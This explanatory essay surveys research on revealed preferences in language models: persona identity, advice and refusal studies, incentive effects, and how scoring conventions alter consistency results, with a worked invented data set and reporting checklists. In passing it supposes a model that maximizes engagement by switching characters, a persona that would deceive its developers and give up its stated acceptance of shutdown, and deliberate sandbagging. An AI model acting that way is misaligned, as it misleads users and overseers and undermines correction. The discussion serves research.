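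It is uncertain how much of a model's behavior the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the network could be an alien agent with its own goals that only plays the Assistant. At the other, it could be like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. Between these, training might produce a simple mechanism that selects which character speaks. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch characters until one holds the user's attention. Its choices across conversations could then fit a preference for engagement, even if none of the characters cares about engagement.

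One of their experiments looked for preferences outside the Assistant's replies. They wrote a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between two tasks, with heads leading to a probability problem about dice and tails to a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The message broke off after "it came up", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it. The model wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. They repeated this with all 25 combinations of five tasks that the model prefers and five that it avoids, assigning heads to each task in turn. The trained model usually favored the outcome that led to the preferred task, while the pretrained version gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

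The Assistant wasn't speaking in these prompts, so its preferences affected text it didn't write. Marks and colleagues offer three explanations. The network may have adopted the Assistant's preferences as its own, it may have learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would prefer, or the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the network writes. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. If the avoided tasks were all as harmful as the poisoning script, it also doesn't show whether subtler preferences affect text the Assistant doesn't write. Repeating the experiment with two harmless tasks that the Assistant ranks far apart would help test this.

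### Where one chooser ends and another begins

Beckmann and Butlin consider which entities could count as minds and end with three candidates. For a consistency test, the choice of candidate determines which answers come from the same chooser.

| View | Two answers belong to the same chooser if they come from |
|---|---|
| Virtual instance | The same model in the same conversation |
| Instance-persona | The same model in the same conversation, with no change of persona in between |
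| Model-persona | The same model in the same persona, in any conversation |

On the virtual instance view, an experiment that asks one question per conversation records one choice from each of many choosers. The answer frequencies still describe how each chooser was disposed to answer at the start of its conversation, but a cycle among the answers (A over B, B over C, C over A) doesn't make any chooser inconsistent. Researchers usually test answers from separate conversations for consistency as a single record, which fits the model-persona view much better.

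The case for treating a conversation as a unit depends on how much information passes between its steps. Beckmann and Butlin report the philosopher Jonathan Birch's argument that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step to the next, and that the lasting speaker is an illusion. They reply that a model also uses stored activations from earlier tokens. To predict the token after the first hundred, Llama 3 70B uses 64,000 links to these activations (8 heads in each of 80 layers, for 100 positions), and each link carries 128 numbers. Some of this information resembles an intention. Researchers found that when Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", it represented the word "rabbit" before it began the line, and this representation guided the words leading up to the rhyme.

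A defender of Birch's view can point out that the stored activations are computed from the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin acknowledge that another server with the same weights can rebuild them almost exactly from the text. But a different model would compute different activations and might finish the line with a different word, so Beckmann and Butlin think a conversation that switches models contains two minds in succession. The philosopher David Chalmers disagrees and counts the whole conversation as one individual. An experimenter using an app that switches models automatically would have to choose between these views before testing the answers for consistency.

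The same issue arises when the persona changes. Suppose a model says early in a conversation that it would rather be shut down than deceive its developers, then drifts into the Aura character and says the reverse. On the virtual instance view, one chooser has changed its preferences, while on the instance-persona view there are two choosers and neither has contradicted itself. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to Phineas Gage, a railroad worker whose personality changed after an iron rod passed through his head, and whom we still regard as the same person. Like Gage, who kept his memories, the new persona has access to everything from before the change, which is a reason to count one chooser. A reason to count two is that each then has coherent preferences.

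The model-persona view fits the intuition that a user who grows attached to Aura, loses the account, and coaxes the same model back into that character has found Aura again. The main objection is that no memory connects the two conversations. The view also requires personas to be distinct enough to recognize across conversations, and the evidence for that is partial so far. Beckmann and Butlin find some support for three such personas: the assistant, an evil character, and Aura. They add that if training left a model with only the assistant, there would be one chooser per model, and it would be reasonable to attribute preferences to the model.

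### Preferences as explanations of behavior

Interpretationism goes back to the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) roughly states it as the view that something has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if we can explain its behavior well by treating it as rational and attributing those states to it. On this view, whether a model really prefers tea depends only on how well attributing that preference to it explains its behavior.

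An interpretationist attributes preferences to whichever entity makes the behavior easiest to predict. Consider a model with a tea-loving persona and a juice-loving persona, each called up by its own prompt. Treating the model as one chooser that is indifferent between the drinks predicts each answer correctly half the time, while treating the personas as two choosers predicts every answer. If no prompt determines which ranking the model will follow, assuming two choosers doesn't improve predictions of the first answer in a conversation. It improves predictions of later answers only if the model keeps following the same ranking.

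Interpretationists disagree about which entity to attribute preferences to. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman attribute desires to the model as it runs in one conversation: to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to achieve any goals in the prompt. Beckmann and Butlin object that this account would fail to predict Aura, which can appear without anyone giving the model new goals. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that, at least on Dennett's account, characters in conversations exist and have mental states, because attributing beliefs and desires to them predicts a conversation more efficiently than lower-level descriptions do.

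For interpretationism, a good fit within one choice experiment is weak evidence of preferences, since even choices made by coin toss fit a mixture of rankings. A harder test is whether preferences measured in one setting predict behavior in another. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) states that the field lacks a systematic way to test this for beliefs. Three recent studies have tried to test it for preferences. Besides prediction, some philosophers would want evidence of a representation inside the network that functions as a preference. Gilg and colleagues' probes were meant to find one.

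### Advice, refusals and accuracy

Slama and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, asked five models which of two entities they preferred, for all 2,556 pairs of 72 entities. They then asked which of the two a user should donate to, in separate conversations, so the earlier answers can't have influenced the advice. The rankings from the two questions correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided $100,000 among 36 of the entities, the amounts correlated with their preferences at 0.80 to 0.91.

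These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are similar questions, and a model could answer both from the same learned impression of which charities are good. The pairwise advice prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have led the models to use their own preferences.

Refusals are a better test because they are a different kind of behavior. The models refused more often when a pair included less-preferred entities, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. The reasons they gave also varied with preference. Three models called the donation a personal decision in 51 to 61 percent of refusals involving the least-preferred quarter of entities, compared with 96 to 99 percent for the most-preferred quarter.

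The preferences had much less effect on how well the models worked. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn a donation for a particular entity. Two models were more accurate when they preferred the entity, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear relationship. In one of the first two, the correlation was 0.64, but accuracy rose only from 88.9 to 89.5 percent between its least and most preferred entities. On longer tasks that required tools, they found no significant effect in any model, though they tested only ten entities per model and could have missed a small effect.

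Slama and colleagues suggest that training to be helpful may overwhelm the preferences, or that the preferences may be shallow associations that never had much force. If the preferences belong to the Assistant, the lack of an effect on accuracy may instead reflect that character's values, rather than showing that it has none. A conscientious accountant with a favorite charity is just as careful with another charity's figures. Slama and colleagues didn't directly measure sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

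### Preferred outcomes as incentives

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested effort on tasks where quality can vary more. Seven models competed with essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese for a promised outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas. The researchers took outcomes from the top and bottom thirds of each model's fitted scale and had three other language models judge the resulting pairs of work without seeing the promised outcome. They made the same kind of comparison for other changes to the prompt.

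| Difference between the two prompts | Version counted | Share of comparisons it won |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred or dispreferred outcome | Preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort, or none | Appeal for effort | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" or "a skilled essayist" | World-class | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, or no stated outcome | Harmful outcome | 40.5% |

The 95 percent interval for the preferred outcomes runs from 48.7 to 53.6 percent, so any effect is small. Wider gaps in utility didn't produce larger differences in quality, and letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help. An appeal for effort did improve their work, so they weren't already doing their best. The researchers conclude that coherent choices between outcomes shouldn't be taken as evidence that the outcomes motivate a model, and that apparently misaligned preferences aren't necessarily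 a safety concern.

However, models wrote worse when a win would fund something harmful, so a promised outcome can affect their work. The fitted scales covered religions, animals, countries and policies, and may not have included anything the models would object to as strongly. An aversion to harm could influence effort even if a preference for pandas over cockroaches doesn't. The result for "world-class" fits the idea that quality depends on which character is writing, and a good essayist may put in the same effort whoever benefits. So the study is strong evidence against treating the fitted utilities as general incentives, but weaker evidence that no preferences guide the models' behavior.

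### Predicting the effect of a new prompt

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, estimated preferences from decisions with uncertain outcomes. GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout read medical cases and could diagnose an illness, rule it out, or defer the decision. In separate conversations, each model stated the probability $p$ that the patient was ill. With $c_{FP}$ for the cost of a false alarm, $c_{FN}$ for the cost of a missed illness and $c_D$ for the cost of deferring, the expected costs are

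$$\text{diagnose: } c_{FP}(1-p), \qquad \text{rule out: } c_{FN}\,p, \qquad \text{defer: } c_D.$$

Say the loss is 1 for wrongly diagnosing an illness, 4 for missing one and 0.5 for deferring. If the probability of illness is 0.3, the expected losses are 0.7 for diagnosing it, 1.2 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer. At a probability of 0.6 they are 0.4, 2.4 and 0.5, so it should diagnose the illness. Yamin and colleagues inferred the ratios between the losses from each model's decisions.

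The fitted costs matched between 61 and 82 percent of each model's decisions, while the costs the models reported when asked matched only 24 to 60 percent. The comparison favors the fitted costs because Yamin and colleagues estimated them from the same decisions. In some settings the models also deferred almost every time, which is easy to match with a deferral cost near zero. Even so, a gap as large as GPT-5's at minimal reasoning (82 percent for fitted costs, 24 to 28 percent for reported costs) suggests that the priorities it reported predicted its choices poorly.

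They then used the fitted costs to predict how much a new prompt would improve the decisions. When they told the models which costs to use, predicted and actual improvements correlated at 0.56. When they instead supplied the correct probability of illness, the correlation was −0.26, so larger predicted improvements tended to go with smaller actual ones. Refitting the costs to the decisions made under the new prompts raised the correlations to 0.91 and 0.75, but this doesn't test forecasting, because the refitted costs were derived from the same decisions they are meant to explain.

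Yamin and colleagues infer that supplying a probability also changed the models' effective preferences, making them act as if they were more averse to deferring. But the forecast may have failed because the original estimates were too poor to predict anything, since a model that nearly always defers gives little evidence of how it weighs false alarms against missed illnesses. Errors in the stated probabilities are a less likely cause, because adding noise to them or averaging five replies barely changed the estimates.

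If the preferences did change, they can't belong to the weights alone, because the weights were the same under both prompts. They would belong to the model together with its instructions and the information it is given. To learn how a diagnostic system weighs missed illnesses against false alarms, a hospital would then have to test it with the prompt the hospital plans to use, and test it again after any change to that prompt, even the addition of a probability.

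## One data set scored under each convention, and what to report

Published experiments differ in their models, options and tests, so comparing them can't show how much the scoring convention alone changes a result. This section therefore scores one invented data set under each convention, so that the model's behavior stays fixed and only the scoring changes.

### Six invented probabilities

Suppose a model chooses between X, Y and Z, two at a time, and answers with a single letter at temperature 1. When the experimenter shows the alphabetically earlier option first, the model picks X over Y with probability 0.9, Y over Z with probability 0.9, and X over Z with probability 0.6. When the experimenter reverses the order, these probabilities fall to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The numbers are hypothetical and exact, so we can ignore sampling error for now.

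An experimenter who uses only the alphabetical order finds majorities that fit the ranking X, Y, Z. The mixture condition fails, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 is 1.2, which is over the limit of 1. If the experimenter asks each question once, the three answers can form a cycle in either direction, with total probability

$$0.9\times0.9\times0.4 + 0.1\times0.1\times0.6 = 0.33,$$

so 67 percent of such triples fit a ranking. The reversed order alone gives majorities that fit the opposite ranking, Z, Y, X. It also passes the mixture test with a sum of 0.6, and 80 percent of its triples fit a ranking.

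Averaging the probabilities over the two orders gives 0.65, 0.65 and 0.4. The majorities then form a cycle, with X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, although neither order had one. For each pair, the majority matches the one from the order with the stronger preference, which is the alphabetical order for the first two pairs and the reversed order for the third. The mixture condition holds, because the sums of 1.2 and 0.6 average to 0.9. If the experimenter picks an order at random for each question, a cycle has probability 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.35 × 0.4, or about 0.30, so 70 percent of triples fit a ranking. If all three questions share one randomly chosen order, 73.5 percent of triples fit a ranking.

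The experimenter could instead correct for position by averaging the log-odds, as Buchanan and Foster do. The odds of X over Y are 9 to 1 in one order and 2 to 3 in the other. Averaging their logarithms gives odds of $\sqrt{9\times 2/3}$, or about 2.45 to 1, which is a probability of 0.71. The same steps give 0.71 for Y over Z and 0.38 for X over Z. The cycle remains, but the mixture condition now narrowly fails, with a sum of 1.04.

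| Convention | X over Y | Y over Z | X over Z | Majorities | First two minus third | Mixture of rankings | Single-answer triples that fit a ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical order | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | X, Y, Z | 1.20 | Impossible | 67% |
| Alphabetical order, temperature 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | X, Y, Z | 1.00 | Possible | 100% |
| Reversed order | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Z, Y, X | 0.60 | Possible | 80% |
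| Average probability | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.40 | Cycle | 0.90 | Possible | 70% |
| Average log-odds | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.38 | Cycle | 1.04 | Impossible | 66% |
| Coin toss, for comparison | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | All tied | 0.50 | Possible | 75% |

The two averages give different results for the mixture, and we can't tell from the data which is right. The log-odds method splits each pair's two probabilities into a preference and a position bias (1.30 logits for the first two pairs and 0.90 for the third). Any two probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 can be split this way, so a perfect split isn't evidence that position adds a fixed number of logits.

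In all six questions, the model's more likely answer is the first option shown. At temperature 0, the model would therefore look perfectly consistent in either order, and averaging over both orders would give the same row as the coin toss.

Fitting one utility scale to the average probabilities gives yet another answer. The best Bradley-Terry scale puts X slightly above Y and Y slightly above Z. Its predicted probabilities are 0.52 for X over Y, 0.52 for Y over Z and 0.53 for X over Z, although the model picks Z over X 60 percent of the time.

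### Matching the convention to the question

Testing whether a trading partner could exploit the model requires single answers rather than majorities, because a trader deals with one sample at a time. Suppose the model holds X. The trader offers to swap it for Z, then Z for Y, then Y for X, and charges a fee each time that is too small to affect the choice. If every offer comes in a new conversation with the options in alphabetical order, the model has a 32 percent chance (0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9) of accepting all three swaps, in which case it holds X again and has paid three fees.

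A trader who controls the order can do better by always listing the new option first, which raises the probability of a full loop to 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 65 percent. A model that follows the ranking X, Y, Z with a 10 percent chance of error on every pair would complete the loop 8 percent of the time. The model's owner could not learn about this risk from any row of the table above, because the order of the options is fixed, random or corrected for in each one.

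Buchanan and Foster give this risk as a reason to care about transitivity, since a counterparty could extract wealth from a model whose choices cycle. But they correct for position before computing their transitivity scores. The scores are therefore suited to testing whether a model ranks portfolios consistently, and could miss cycles that a trader creates by choosing the order in which the portfolios appear.

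Estimating how much money is at stake also requires prices. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) gives the example of a shopper who spends 11 on one bundle when a second would have cost 8, and at other prices spends 9 on the second when the first would have cost 7. A trader could buy the second bundle for 8 and sell it to the shopper for 9, then buy the first for 7 and sell it for 11, making a profit of 5. The choices among X, Y and Z show only that a loop is possible, since nobody asked what the model would pay for each swap.

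A forecast of how a deployed model will behave should be based on the prompt and settings it will have in use. If a shopping app always lists products alphabetically, the alphabetical row is the one to report, and the 0.65 from averaging would badly underestimate how often the model picks X over Y. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, similarly advises evaluators to match real conditions of use as far as is practical.

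If users see both orders, the experimenter should weight each order by how often it occurs. The next table shows how the verdicts depend on the share of questions in alphabetical order.

| Share in alphabetical order | Majorities | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | Z, Y, X | Possible |
| 20% to 67% | Cycle | Possible |
| 67% to 75% | Cycle | Impossible |
| Over 75% | X, Y, Z | Impossible |

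Equal weights are therefore as much an assumption about use as any others.

Sometimes a forecast only has to get the order of the options right, not the exact frequencies. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which compares what models report about themselves with what they do, collected the reports at temperature 0 and measured behavior under other settings. The paper says this mismatch can shift predicted levels but is harmless for comparing orderings. In the invented data, temperature 0 correctly predicts that X will beat Z in alphabetical order, but not that X will win only 60 percent of the time. For models that reason before answering, even the predicted order can be wrong.

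To claim that the model has a stable ranking, an experimenter needs choice frequencies from several question forms, and should test each form before averaging. Here every majority choice reverses when the order of the options does, so there is no stable ranking to report. If the model were switching between consistent rankings, some mixture of them would fit the answers for each order, but none fits the answers for alphabetical order. An experimenter who saw only the average probabilities could miss this, because a mixture does fit the averages.

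Averages can also mislead when experimenters compare models. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* found that Qwen 3.6 35B and gpt-oss-20b had similar overall rankings in the Moral Machine dilemmas, although some of the separate orderings fitted to each model disagreed. DeepSeek-R1 14B and gpt-oss-20b had dissimilar overall rankings but shared some orderings. Since a user receives only one sampled response, two models that agree on average can still give that user different advice.

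An experimenter who makes a claim about a character has to hold the persona fixed. If the two sets of probabilities had come from two personas instead of two orders, averaging them would produce a majority cycle that neither persona has.

### Existing guidance on reporting

The most relevant published guidance is GUIDE-LLM, a 14-item checklist for behavioral and social scientists. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues introduced it in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026). They had 68 experts rate 29 candidate items, then had 80 experts vote on a revised list, where an item needed more than two thirds of the votes. The checklist covers studies in which a language model is itself the object of study, and researchers have begun to use it, for example in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026).

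The next table lists what a revealed-preference experiment should state and compares it with *GUIDE-LLM*, version 1.1.

| What to state | Does GUIDE-LLM ask for it? |
|---|---|
| Model version | Yes |
| Temperature | Yes |
| Reasoning setting | Yes |
| Samples per prompt | Yes, as the number of runs |
| Rule for mapping outputs to options | Yes, as post-processing |
| Treatment of refusals and ties | Partly, under unusable outputs |
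| Question forms and their weights | Exact prompts, but not weights |
| Persona | Yes, through the prompts and system instructions |
| Random-choice baseline | No |
| Results under a rival convention | Only as an optional comparison of methods |

Other guidance covers less of this ground. The Network's document excludes the interpretation of results. It also excludes propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way and so include preference experiments. The document builds on a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose page *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 2026. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) has its own reporting checklist and tells researchers to limit their conclusions to what the study demonstrated.

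### Why each item matters

Readers need the exact model version because, as Feuerriegel and colleagues point out, a name such as "ChatGPT" covers several models, and companies can change or withdraw them without notice. Song and colleagues listed the revision code of each of the ten open-weight Llama models they tested, so others can download the same files.

Temperature alone can determine the result of a test, as the first two rows of the invented data show. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 published experiments, of which three used temperature 0, five used 1, one used 0.7 and two tried several values. Users can no longer set the temperature on some models, including GPT-5, and experimenters who use those models should say so.

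The reasoning setting matters because a model may choose differently when it reasons first, and default settings differ between companies. *EconEvals* (2025), a set of economic tests for models, kept each model's default, which was no extended reasoning for the Claude models and a high level for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The paper lists these settings, so readers can see that a difference between the Claude and Gemini results might come from the reasoning.

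Readers need the number of samples to judge how far to trust a majority. With ten samples of each question in each order from the invented model, and ties settled by coin toss, about 75 percent of experiments would find the majority cycle in the average probabilities. With ten samples per pair in alphabetical order alone, 27 percent of experiments would find a majority cycle that isn't there.

Listing the random seeds also helps. Song and colleagues used ten seeds to get ten different answers to each prompt, but their published list repeats one seed. Unless that is a typo, each pair has 18 distinct samples instead of 20, which readers could not have learned from the sample count alone.

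Experimenters should also report whether they asked each question in a new conversation. When Wang and colleagues put 25 budget tasks into a single prompt instead of asking them one after another, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B became less consistent, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 did not.

The rule that maps replies to choices can record a choice where the model made none. Before Song and colleagues restricted replies to one token, Llama 3 8B answered one question with "I choose Gamble 1", then "I choose Gamble 2", then "I choose neither", and kept going. A rule that takes the first option named would record Gamble 1, while a stricter rule would mark the answer invalid.

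Readers also need to know how many times the model refused and how the experimenter handled those refusals. Only four of the 12 experiments that Wang and colleagues reviewed reported the share of invalid answers. Without that share, readers can't tell whether a low cycle rate reflects consistent choices or missing ones. Readers need the same information about ties, because Mahajan and colleagues found that allowing neutral answers could raise or remove the agreement between stated and revealed values.

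The average an experimenter reports depends on the question forms and their weights. Even differences in form that seem trivial can matter. Of the 11 failures that Song and colleagues found across both consistency tests, six came from the one format that combined percentages with a dollar sign. Asking more questions in a single form doesn't reveal this problem. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that ordinary confidence intervals cover only repeated sampling at identical settings, and that variation from the choice of prompt doesn't shrink as the number of items grows.

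Readers need the persona prompt because they can't infer the persona from a consistency score. Wang and colleagues gave four models personas that varied in age, education, occupation and other traits, and none of 112 comparisons showed a significant change in the CCEI. The personas did change what the models chose in separate economic games.

A random-choice baseline is needed because consistency percentages are easy to misread. In the invented data, 67 percent of triples in alphabetical order fit a ranking, which is below the 75 percent that coin tosses would score. For budget tasks, Wang and colleagues simulated 100 agents that divided their points at random and confirmed that all four models scored higher. The baseline should use the same menus, number of samples and treatment of ties as the real experiment, since each affects the score for random answers.

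Finally, results under a rival convention show whether the conclusion depends on the experimenter's choices. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results can rest on implicit assumptions and conflate different notions of performance. *Hidden Measurement Error* cites a re-evaluation by Baumann and colleagues of studies in which language models labeled data. Changing the model or prompt led to a wrong conclusion for 31 percent of the hypotheses, and deliberately picking the configuration could reverse the sign of 68 percent of the significant effects. The rates for preference experiments could be higher or lower.

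The rival convention should be one that could plausibly change the answer. For the invented model, reporting results with the options in alphabetical order at both temperature 1 and temperature 0 would show the same ranking twice. Adding results with the order reversed would show that the ranking depends on which option comes first. An experimenter who has kept every response with its prompt can often rescore the data without running the model again, as Song and colleagues did by applying the majority and mixture tests to the same 60,000 answers.
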